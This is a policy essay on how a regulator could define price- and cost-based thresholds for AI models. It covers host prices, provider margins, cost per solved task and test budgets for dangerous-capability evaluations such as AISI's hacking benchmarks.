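In an invented example, five hosts charge $0.20, $0.25, $0.30, $0.40 and $1.76 per million output tokens, so the highest price is 8.8 times the lowest. They handle 50%, 25%, 15%, 8% and 2% of the model's traffic respectively. The simple average is $0.58, about double what it would be without the most expensive host, which handles only 2% of the traffic. The median is $0.30 and the average weighted by volume is $0.27.

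Researchers have used the simple average because it requires only a price list. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) prices each open-weight model at the mean output price of the hosts listed on Hugging Face. That is reasonable for an experiment, but in a law it would let a single overpriced host change a model's status. One extreme price affects the median less, and the median has some precedent in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, which measures a model's speed either at the developer's own service or as the median across providers.

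Weighting prices by volume comes closest to what customers pay, but hosts don't normally publish their traffic, so a regulator would have to require them to report it. The number of hosts offering a model can't substitute for volume, since Li and colleagues found that some widely offered models had little use. Requiring these reports is worthwhile for a total-spending rule, because multiplying the weighted average price by the total number of tokens gives total spending at list prices. Large customers may pay less under private contracts.

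An affordability rule should use the price of the cheapest host that can do the task, not an average, because a person who wants to complete the task cheaply will look for that host. In the example, that price is $0.20 if the host works properly. A usable definition of "properly", from He et al., is accuracy within five percentage points of the best host and availability above 90%. The regulator would need to keep a dated record of its test, because the cheapest qualifying host changed in 4 of 17 cases within 13 days, even though prices mostly stayed the same.

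The rule also has to specify which countries' hosts count. New York's clause counted only prices in the United States. That made sense for training, but a customer can often buy inference from a host abroad. If a foreign host is cheaper and accepts customers from the regulator's country, an affordability rule should count its price. The rule then also has to name a source and date for the exchange rate, or a model near the threshold could cross it because the exchange rate changed.

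### Discounts, cached input and subscriptions

A single host can charge several prices for one model. Doubleword's *Open-weight models, wholesale prices* lists a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at $0.48 per million output tokens for asynchronous requests, which don't need an immediate reply, and $0.30 for batch requests. Doubleword charges the same price for both types of request on another model, Muse-Spark-Open. Some providers also vary prices by time of day. He and colleagues confirmed that one developer charged peak and off-peak rates, while the service they used to reach it showed a flat rate.

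The test should use the cheapest class of service that can complete the task. A thousand independent questions can be sent as one batch. If an agent makes 50 calls that each depend on the last, waiting for 50 batches in a row is usually too slow, so the agent needs a faster and often more expensive service. The test should use priority service, which costs extra for speed, only when the task has a deadline.

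Cached input can matter more than any of these discounts. The agent described earlier reads 1,275,000 tokens over 50 calls, although its final history has only 50,000. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 per million tokens of cached input. Reading would cost $10.20 if all input were charged at the fresh price, but about $0.65 if each token were charged at that price only once, ignoring any fee for storing the cache. A $5 threshold would give opposite results for the same model on the same task, so the rule has to specify how much caching to assume. The assumption should match what an ordinary customer can get without special effort.

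Subscriptions have no fixed price per token. The draft on open technology puts their price at about $20 to $30 per user per month, or $200 for the most expensive plans. A customer who gets 10 million tokens from a $200 plan pays $20 per million, and one who gets 100 million pays $2. The draft instead uses per-token prices for closed models, because each use costs the provider something and so these prices are probably closer to a market equilibrium.

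Per-token prices are a good default, but they can overstate what a dangerous task costs. If the task would cost $60 at per-token prices and a $20 monthly plan allows enough use to finish it, a customer needs only $20. An affordability rule should use the lower figure. For a total-spending rule, the regulator can add up subscription revenue without converting it into tokens.

### Pricing closed models and locally run open models

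Some researchers price closed models at per-token rates and keep open-weight models out of the main dollar comparison. Adeyemi and colleagues, for example, averaged the change in cost over only the four closed models and handled the four open-weight models separately, at public prices. Separating them is defensible in a study of how prompts affect spending, but a law that applies one threshold to both kinds of model needs directly comparable dollar figures.

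*Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn, 2026) compares the cost of a closed model and an open one, but measures cost differently for each. It prices the closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at Google's per-token rates and the open one, Gemma 4 E4B, at the rent for a single consumer graphics card. Running the same set of database tasks cost $226.64 on average with Gemini and $0.58 with Gemma, a ratio of 390.

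The $0.58 pays for a little over three hours at $0.18 an hour, the highest rent that Glenn found. At the lowest, $0.14, the ratio would be about 500. Neither figure includes time when the card is idle, whereas Google's prices have to cover idle machines, staff and profit. The software also differed, since Glenn's program avoids sending the model duplicate questions. The comparison shows how cheaply a company could do this work on its own hardware, but a regulator couldn't use the ratio to determine how much cheaper one model is than the other.

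## Check how far prices reflect commercial strategy

Google's profit margin accounts for part of the gap between Gemini's price and the rent for Gemma's graphics card, and outsiders can't tell how much. Providers set list prices to cover the cost of running a model, but also to win customers, pay for research or ration scarce chips. The best evidence of this is a price change on an unchanged model, since neither the model's size nor its ability can explain it.

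### The GPT-5.6 Luna price cut

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three models it had launched three weeks earlier, by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the new prices as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so the old ones were $1 and $6. For a task with 20,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, the cost changed as follows:

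Before: 0.02 × $1 + 0.1 × $6 = $0.62

After: 0.02 × $0.20 + 0.1 × $1.20 = $0.124

The cut would have changed Luna's legal status under two of the rules described earlier, in opposite directions. The thresholds here are invented.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts at the task that $100 buys | 161 | 806 |
| Per-token rule: covers models above $5 per million output tokens | Covered | Not covered |
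| Affordability rule: covers models that do the task for less than $0.50 | Not covered | Covered |

OpenAI announced no change in what Luna could do. The only change relevant to risk was in access, because the same sum now bought five times as many attempts. The affordability rule would therefore have correctly started covering the model, while a per-token rule, which uses price as a sign of size, would have mistakenly stopped covering it.

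OpenAI attributed the lower prices to efficiency, but the gains it quantified are much smaller than the price cut. Better kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chip, reduced serving costs by 20%, and other experiments raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If these gains were separate and both applied fully to Luna, its cost would have fallen to about 0.8 ÷ 1.15 = 70% of the old level, whereas its price fell to 20% of the old level. The rest of the price cut came either from savings that OpenAI did not itemise (it mentions years of improvements) or from a thinner margin.

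Price changes across the rest of the model family suggest that profit margin played a part. OpenAI cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20% but left the price of its most powerful model, Sol, unchanged. Sol's customers instead got a new "Fast mode", which runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. Engineering savings may have been larger on Luna, but they alone are unlikely to explain why OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, Terra's by 20% and Sol's not at all.

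Competition is a better explanation for the pattern. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that price cuts often come months after a launch and points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Luna's input price had matched that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, and was now a fifth of it. Willison moved a demonstration website from a Google model to Luna because of the cut. Economists call this penetration pricing, in which a company accepts a lower margin to gain users.

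### What else goes into a list price

Developers also have to recover the cost of training, which a formula for running costs leaves out. The investor Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that a company in Anthropic's position can spend $10 on inference, earn $50 and put the profit into training. On those figures, inference accounts for a fifth of the price. A host that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to recover the cost of training it.

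How much a developer can charge above cost depends on its market power. The economist DeLong describes SemiAnalysis's argument that chips and electricity will be scarce until at least 2027, so a company with one of the best models can base its price on the value of the work. If a model finishes a $500 job using $5 of computing, the provider can charge far more than $5 until a rival offers the same quality.

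Investors' money can push prices below cost. Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2024, by Tunguz's account, so its customers as a group paid well below cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are still below serving cost and that private lenders fund the difference. That is an investment analyst's judgement, and price lists can't settle it, because either an efficient model or lenders' funding could explain a low price. Companies can also subsidise a model with profits from other businesses, such as cloud computing or advertising.

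Companies that build products on language models can also subsidize their users. The Information reported that Cursor, a coding tool, had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Its revenue did not cover the direct cost of its service, so its users could get a model's work for less than it cost to supply.

UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* explains that a provider without enough chips to meet demand can limit customers' use, raise prices or take computing power from training. Only a price rise would appear on a price list. OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division when new users surged in March 2025, and Anthropic's subscribers have complained of reaching their limits sooner.

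OpenAI lets people use Terra for free in ChatGPT Work and Codex, but charges API customers (those whose own software sends the requests) $12 per million output tokens. A provider may offer free use as advertising or in return for permission to train on people's conversations. For free use, the list-price formula would give a cost of zero, even though the model costs money to run.

### Estimating the margin from a guessed model size

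If regulators knew a provider's margin, they could work back from its price to its serving cost. One way to estimate the margin is to guess the model's size and calculate what it should cost to run. Suppose that Claude Mythos 5 uses 1.3 trillion active parameters per token. Reading a million tokens would take:

2 × (1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>) × 10<sup>6</sup> = 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP

A chip with a peak speed of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 60% of that speed, would take about 0.24 hours to process the million input tokens. At $3.30 an hour, that would cost $0.79, which leaves a 92% margin on the $10 price. Generating a million output tokens depends on memory speed and would cost about $12.50, which leaves a 75% margin on the $50 price. With a typical mix of fresh, cached and generated tokens, this method gives an overall margin of 88% to 89% for Mythos 5 and 83% to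 84% for Claude Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper model.

The estimated margin is not very sensitive to the assumed model size. If Mythos 5 were half the assumed size, the margin on input would be 96%, and if it were twice the size, 84%. A plausible margin is therefore weak evidence that the assumed size is right. The uncertainty also grows when a regulator works backwards from price to cost. At an 83% margin, serving costs 17 cents of each dollar of revenue, while at 89% it costs 11 cents, so a margin six points lower means a cost more than 50% higher.

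Because input and output margins differ, a regulator that took 85% off every price would put the cost of Mythos 5's output at $7.50 per million tokens instead of $12.50, and so underestimate what long reasoning costs to supply.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gave firmer figures. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the tokens served to customers. These figures give a gross margin of about 85%, which *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) also attributes to the prospectus. This margin is within the range estimated from guessed model sizes, but it covers the whole company, including subscriptions, rather than any one model.

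The margin depends heavily on which costs are counted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure in the same six months. Subtracting all $8.945 billion from revenue would leave a margin of 45%. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had used computing data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. Depending on which margin is used, the cost of serving could be 15% or 56% of the price, a nearly fourfold difference.

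Companies have some freedom in how they classify inference spending. The Information reports that some start-ups record part of it as marketing, which raises their gross margin without changing their total losses. A rule based on serving cost would therefore have to state whether inference for free users counts.

The margin also changes quickly. It was 40% in 2025, with $2.7 billion spent on inference, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing, points out that total computing costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. They rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, based on the research firm Sacra's figure that revenue was 1.72 times computing costs.

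Much of that rise came from the way Anthropic buys computing capacity. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares the company to an airline that leases its planes. Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it whether or not customers use it. One more request costs very little while there is spare capacity, but once the machines are full, the company has to rent more at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which the filing says "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its long contracts.

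Serving cost can therefore mean the average cost of a token or the cost of one additional token, and the cost of an additional token can rise from almost nothing to well above the average within a few months. A statute that used serving cost would have to specify the average and the period over which to calculate it. Otherwise, duties could start or stop applying to a model because its developer had misjudged demand a year earlier.

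Even the filing does not let a regulator calculate that average because, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out, it gives no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on terms that the company does not disclose. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require figures like those it already collects from oil companies, which report their production, average price and average cost per barrel. They also want a common definition of a token. A regulator would still need separate figures for each model, since a company-wide average could hide one model sold at a loss and another at a margin of 95%.

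### Long prompts and the price of attention

Some price differences do have a technical basis. OpenAI charges twice its usual input price and 1.5 times its usual output price for GPT-5.6 requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. These policies roughly match Epoch AI's finding, described earlier, that the delay per token grew for Terra but not for Claude Sonnet 5.

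On the fitted curve for Terra, excluding the fixed delay at the start, each input token takes about twice as long to process in an 850,000-token prompt as in a 50,000-token one. That is close to the surcharge, which roughly doubles the price per input token. But the surcharge begins at 272,000 tokens, where each token takes only about 30% longer than in the 50,000-token prompt. Processing time grows smoothly with prompt length, while the price of Terra's input jumps from $0.54 for a 272,000-token prompt to $1.09 for a 273,000-token one.

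Time is an imperfect guide to cost, and Epoch AI warns that prices may not reflect cost at all. But the comparison suggests that OpenAI's surcharge at least partly reflects extra work, whereas most of the cut to Luna's price doesn't reflect a reduction in work.

The two pricing policies can make one model's cost rise faster than another's in a test that relies on long histories. Rereading 100,000 cached tokens with Claude Opus 5 costs 5 cents, and rereading 900,000 costs 45 cents, nine times as much. With OpenAI's surcharge, the same increase in length would multiply the cost by 18. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, avoids the surcharge by compressing its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens. A tester should let the program compress its history too if it can still complete the task, and apply the surcharge only when the task needs more than 272,000 tokens at once.

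### Why open-weight prices stay closer to cost

When several hosts run the same weights, each can take customers from the others by charging less. None of them has to recover training costs, and none can claim to have a better model. In theory, the price should fall until it barely covers the most efficient hosts' costs.

Closed models can also have several sellers, but that does not create the same competition. Amazon sells GPT-5.6 through its Bedrock service, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) reports price cuts that matched OpenAI's in date and size. A regulator that averaged the two sellers' prices would count one company's pricing decision twice.

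Competition among hosts of open-weight models does not bring every price to cost. The price differences between hosts in the last section, up to 8.8-fold for one model, are too large for that. A developer may also sell its own service at a loss to attract users, which would force other hosts to match the price or lose business. Hosts' prices cluster around the developer's official price, which could mean that the hosts have similar costs or that none of them can charge more than the developer does.

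A licence can also keep out the hosts that could run a model most cheaply. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Terms like these protect the developer's own sales and keep the model's price higher than it would be under open competition.

Open-weight models may also hold down the prices of closed ones, but analysts disagree about how much. DeLong, in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, expects any lead at the frontier to disappear within months as open-weight models undercut closed ones. SemiAnalysis, whose argument DeLong sets out elsewhere, considers open models still noticeably worse for serious knowledge work and therefore little threat to premium prices. OpenAI's July price cuts are consistent with both views, because the company lowered the price of the model that competes most directly with cheap alternatives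 and kept the price of its best one.

The price gap between an open and a closed model is a poor measure of how much more computation the closed one needs, because it also reflects training costs, the provider's market power and any subsidy on either side. An open-weight model priced at $0.48 per million output tokens would have cost 8% as much as Luna on July 29 and 40% as much on July 30, with no change to either model's weights.

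### When price is the right measure anyway

All of this is a reason not to use price to estimate model size or computation. It matters much less under an affordability rule, because someone buying tokens from OpenAI pays the same whether the company makes or loses money on the sale.

Serving cost would be a worse measure than list price. Suppose a task costs $60 at a closed model's list price, of which $9 is serving cost, and a rule covers models that can do the task for less than $15. A test based on serving cost would cover the model, although no customer could buy the work for less than $60. If a model were subsidised, the same test could exempt it even though customers could buy the work for less than $15.

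The argument holds best for a closed model that people can use only by paying the published price. Private discounts do little to weaken it. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers lower token rates to companies that commit to minimum spending over several years, but someone planning a single crime is unlikely to sign such a contract. Usage limits weaken the argument more. A person who needs a few expensive answers can buy them at the list price, but a fraud that needs millions of requests may hit the provider's limits, in which case the price alone would overstate what the fraudster could do.

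A developer's high price protects nobody if the model has open weights. If a developer charged $100 per million tokens for such a model, users could download it and run it on a rented machine instead. Someone who already owns suitable hardware would pay little more than the cost of electricity. For open-weight models, the test should use the price at the cheapest capable host or the cost of running the model privately, whichever is lower.

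Stolen access is harder to deal with. A thief using someone else's account pays nothing, because the owner gets the bill. Price still limits how much the thief can do if the account has a spending cap. A $1,000 cap would have allowed about 1,600 attempts at the earlier task before Luna's price cut and about 8,000 after it. If thieves copy the weights, only the cost of hardware limits them, whatever the provider charges. No price threshold can account for that, which is one reason to base duties to secure a model on something other than its price.

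Serving cost is still useful in an affordability rule because it indicates how far a price could fall. A developer with an 85% margin could cut its price to less than a sixth of the current level without selling below its average cost, and OpenAI cut Luna's price to a fifth in one day. Hosts of open-weight models usually have less room to cut, so lowering their prices depends more on better chips and software. A regulator could decide coverage by price and ask closed developers to report serving costs in confidence. In the example above, the $60 model would not be covered, but the regulator would know that a single price cut could bring it under the rule.

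## Fix the task and the budget before comparing costs

An affordability rule can't rank models by price per token, even where prices follow costs closely. Customers want a finished task, and a model with a low price per token may generate far more tokens than other models, fail more often or never succeed.

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026) compares the cost of running eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, from competition mathematics to agent tasks. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. Moon (2026) explains in *The Price of Thinking* that hidden reasoning caused the reversals on single questions, and that extra turns and longer histories also contributed on agent tasks.

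Those bills don't reflect whether the answers were right. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents lay out analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 and used 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 and used 34.5 million. GLM-5.3 would be cheaper per attempt only if its price per token were less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's, and its layouts would still score lower.

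### Cost per solved task

Cost per solved task is the average spending per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. It combines price, attempt length and failure rate in one figure. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) explains how to measure it.

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $1 ÷ 0.2 = $5 per solved task. A model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3 ÷ 0.9 = $3.33 per solved task, a third less even though each attempt costs three times as much. If a model never succeeds, its cost per solved task is infinite, however low its price per attempt.

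The division works when attempts are independent, because a 20% chance of success then means an average of five attempts per success. But attempts often aren't independent. Suppose a model costs $1 per attempt, always solves one task in five, and always fails the other four. Pooling the attempts gives the same $5 per success, but the cost is actually $1 for the task it can solve and infinite for the others. Testers should therefore run each task several times and calculate a separate cost for each.

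A cost comparison also needs a rule for combining tasks. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and attempts succeed 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on another. With equal numbers of attempts on each task, total spending divided by total successes is $2. Averaging the two tasks' costs per success, $1.11 and $10, gives $5.56. The lower figure suits a user who will accept a success on either task, and the higher one suits a user who has to finish both.

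The formula also assumes that the user can tell for free whether an attempt succeeded. A hacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, but someone with five different answers to a chemistry question may not know which is right. If checking each answer costs $2, the cost per solved task rises to $15 for the cheaper model and $5.56 for the other.

Mistakes can add their own costs. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, added a price for each error and found that, on hard mathematics questions, reasoning models became the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. In the misuse case, if every failed intrusion costs the attacker a $10 account, a success costs $45 with the cheaper model and $4.44 with the other. A regulator that leaves out the costs of checking and mistakes will underestimate an attacker's costs and cover some models unnecessarily, which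 is safer than failing to cover models that it should.

A statute should also state whether its dollar figure is the average cost of a success or the amount that makes success likely. If each attempt costs $1 and has a 20% chance of success, the average cost is $5, but spending $5 gives only a 67% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance requires $14.

### Fix the tasks, the prompt and the reasoning setting

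The cost per solved task depends on the test conditions, so a rule needs a reference workload, which is a fixed set of tasks, tools and settings that testers use to measure every model.

Harder tasks cost more. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, reports that token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. The choice of tasks can also change which model is cheaper. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's model cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. This keeps infinite costs out of the average, but it also excludes tasks that only one model can do, which a rule about dangerous abilities must include.

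The wording of the task matters too. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a coding agent working from the original bug report fixed a software fault 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% of the time at high effort. Across ten structured descriptions of the same fault, the success rate was 99.6%. With the original report, low effort would be cheaper per fix only if each attempt cost less than about half as much as a high-effort attempt.

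Testers can't solve this by using each model's default setting, because the defaults differ. Moon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Anthropic documents high effort as the default for Claude Fable 5. At default settings, the cost per correct answer on 30 questions from AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, was 2.5 cents for GPT-5.6 Terra, 7.7 cents for Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.6 cents for Fable 5. Moon included the cost of wrong and missing answers in these figures, as a regulator should.

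The same experiment shows how uncertain such figures are. Fable 5 answered all 30 questions correctly, but one answer cost $1.99, almost a third of the total. Moon also ran Sonnet 5 with the effort explicitly set to high, its documented default, and calls cost 15% more on average than with the setting left blank. The order of the calls may have contributed, or the two requests may differ in some undocumented way. A model's legal status shouldn't depend on a gap of that size measured on 30 questions.

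### AISI's tests with larger budgets

Testers usually stop a model after a set number of tokens to keep costs down. When the UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported results with much higher limits. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran their own private hacking tasks on models released by the end of November 2025, with limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used software that condensed a model's earlier work so that the model could continue for longer. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number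 of percentage points.

At the 50-million-token limit, these longer runs cost AISI about $10 each on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended AISI's work to other fields. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same agent program for all of them. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit more than one answer per attempt. In five of the ten attempts, the program told the model whether each answer was right. The gains below are averages over the six models, with and without this feedback.

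| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Gain, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
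| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 tasks, so the gain is one or two extra tasks per model. The gains in software engineering are small partly because the scores started high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for policymakers, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

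McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's hacking data and found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. One headline measure is the length of hacking task, in human working time, that AISI estimates a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

Even within cybersecurity, the benefit of a larger budget depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. A regulator therefore can't measure the effect of a larger budget on one kind of task and assume it applies to another.

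The rules for submitting answers and the way the budget is split also change the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether it was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. A test should give this feedback only if a real user would have it, as a hacker often does. Splitting the budget across ten separate runs instead of one long run raised the share of exam questions solved from 42% to 61%, assuming someone could pick out the right answer. On FrontierMath, the same change made little difference on average and lowered the scores of some of the newest models. Testers should try both approaches and use the cheaper one.

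### Measure the cost at several limits

The spending limit also affects the cost per solved task. Hardly any attempts succeed when the limit is very low, while a very high limit lets hopeless attempts keep adding to the cost. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult hacking tasks fell and then rose as the limit increased. The following invented figures show the pattern for one model on one task.

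| Spending limit per attempt | Average spent per attempt | Share that succeed | Cost per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $1.00 | 2% | $50 |
| $5 | $4.36 | 30% | $15 |
| $20 | $13.66 | 45% | $30 |
| $100 | $55.66 | 50% | $111 |

A rule that covers models below $20 per solved task would cover this one if testers used a $5 limit, but not if they used any of the other limits. The rule should use the lowest cost per solved task across all limits, because users can stop an attempt whenever they like.

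Testers can use the same set of runs to compare several limits. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends working out from a completed run what a lower limit would have cut off, so that chance differences between runs don't distort the comparison. METR (2026) points out that an agent may plan differently if it knows its budget. A few runs with the lower limit actually in place would show whether that matters.

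A reference workload for a rule on hacking might then look like this. The entries are only examples.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | 40 unpublished intrusion exercises, each with a known human completion time |
| Tools | A command line and a code interpreter, with any paid tools added to the cost |
| Agent program | One published program, plus the developer's own if it does better |
| Reasoning setting | Every setting on sale, using the one with the lowest cost per solved task |
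| Feedback | Only what a real target would reveal |
| Attempts | 20 per task, including discarded and unfinished ones |
| Required success rate | At least 10% on a task |
| Inference budget | Up to $500 per attempt, with the cost calculated at every lower limit |
| Prices | The cheapest capable service on the day of the test |

Requiring a minimum success rate prevents one lucky run from deciding the result, but the rate must fit the severity of the harm. For a catastrophic task, even a 1% chance of success per cheap attempt may be too high, so the regulator should drop the required rate and rely only on the cost per solved task.

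### Brown's curves and Greenblatt's objection

Developers' safety frameworks could adopt the same approach. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed this at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argued that single scores obscure trends that matter for safety, and that evaluators should plot performance against the compute used, measured in tokens, cost or time. Brown also wants preparedness frameworks, which set out how companies will handle dangerous abilities, to account for realistic heavy use.

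Dollars are the best unit of spending for an affordability rule. METR describes two ways to read a curve of score against spending. One can fix the spending and read off the score, or fix the score and read off the spending needed to reach it. Most published evaluations do the first. An affordability rule requires the second, which gives an answer only if the model reaches the score at some budget.

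A rising bill is easy to misread, though, because a model may be spending more on the same task or attempting tasks that would also take a person longer. Ryan Greenblatt makes this distinction in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* and proposes expressing the cost as a share of what a human would charge for the same work.

Suppose a professional charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $2. If a newer model does a 20-hour task for $40, its bill is 20 times as high, but both models cost 2% as much as the professional. If the newer model instead spent $40 on the one-hour task, it would cost 40% as much as the professional, and further gains of that kind would soon cost more than hiring a person. Greenblatt's own graphs use made-up data, but AISI's measurements support the idea. The fewest tokens that any agent needed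 for a task rose almost in proportion to the time a person needed, by a factor of 1.6 to 2 for each doubling of that time.

A July 2026 estimate based on METR's public data puts the share at roughly 3% for current leading models, on tasks they can complete about half the time. The share has not risen as models have improved. The estimate covers only successful runs, which are probably cheaper than typical ones, and it relies on estimated prices because the data don't separate input from output tokens. Including failed runs raises the share for some reasoning models but changes it little for most models.

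Ord concluded from METR's results that the hourly cost of AI work was rising exponentially. Ord's method divides the largest useful budget per task by the length of task a model completes successfully 50% of the time. That budget also covers the model's successes on much longer tasks, so the method overstates the hourly cost. The newer estimate is better evidence about ordinary successful work, but it doesn't show how much a determined user could gain by spending more.

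The AI's cost as a share of the human cost would make a poor legal threshold. At $100 an hour, a 3% share is $3 for a one-hour task but $120 for a 40-hour task, and a criminal cares about the dollar amount. There is also no normal wage for help with a weapon, because most experts would refuse the job. The share is more useful for planning tests. If successful runs typically cost 3% of the human cost, a user could spend about 33 times as much before matching it, and a tester who stops at the typical cost won't learn what the larger budget could achieve.

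### How much spending to test

The right test budget depends on who might misuse the model and how. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at low budgets indicate what people with few resources could do, and results at high budgets what well-resourced groups could do. A few dollars per attempt are enough to test for mass fraud, while the $10,000 suggested earlier is more realistic for help with a biological weapon. At AISI's average cost, $10,000 would pay for about 1,000 runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each.

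In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi would instead have providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, and have evaluators test for dangerous abilities at the maximum budget in deployment. This is simple to check for a closed model, but a limit per call doesn't restrict an agent that makes hundreds of calls or a customer who starts again. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would rely on disclosure by the developer, who can't limit what users spend. An attacker's likely resources are therefore a better basis for setting the test budget than the provider's settings, and they apply to both kinds of model.

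Testing every task at that level would be too expensive. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 at $10 an attempt but $3.5 million at $10,000. A regulator could run the whole set at a modest budget per attempt and reserve the largest budgets for the few tasks that matter most.

Failures are weak evidence unless there are many of them. Five failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose a rule covers models that can do a task for less than $10,000, and each attempt costs $10. To show that a model is outside the rule, testers have to show that it succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, which takes about 3,000 failures in a row and costs $30,000. Testing costs about three times the threshold whenever a single attempt costs much less than the threshold.

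Regulators who extrapolate from smaller runs instead could misjudge a model's success rate at larger budgets. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If that trend continued, the model would reach about 66% with 5 billion tokens, which would cost at least $1,000 at AISI's average. If it levelled off just after 50 million tokens, the success rate would stay near 30%.

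The existing evidence doesn't show which of these to expect. The hacking results were still rising at AISI's limit, but in most of the half-years that Ruiloba Portilla studied, the runs that used the most tokens did not get the highest scores. Some long tasks also require a minimum number of tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen no completed attacks and had no success rate to extrapolate. Counting partial progress helps, so AISI divides this attack into 32 steps.

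AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, and to identify the smallest budget beyond which more compute doesn't help a model complete harder tasks. Until those methods exist, a regulator could use McFadyen and colleagues' test for a plateau, which is a gain of less than one percentage point from a tenfold increase in tokens. It would first have to check that a time limit or a cap on turns hadn't caused the plateau. If a model is still improving at the largest budget the regulator can afford, the measured success rate is only a minimum, and the developer should either pay for longer tests or accept the duties.

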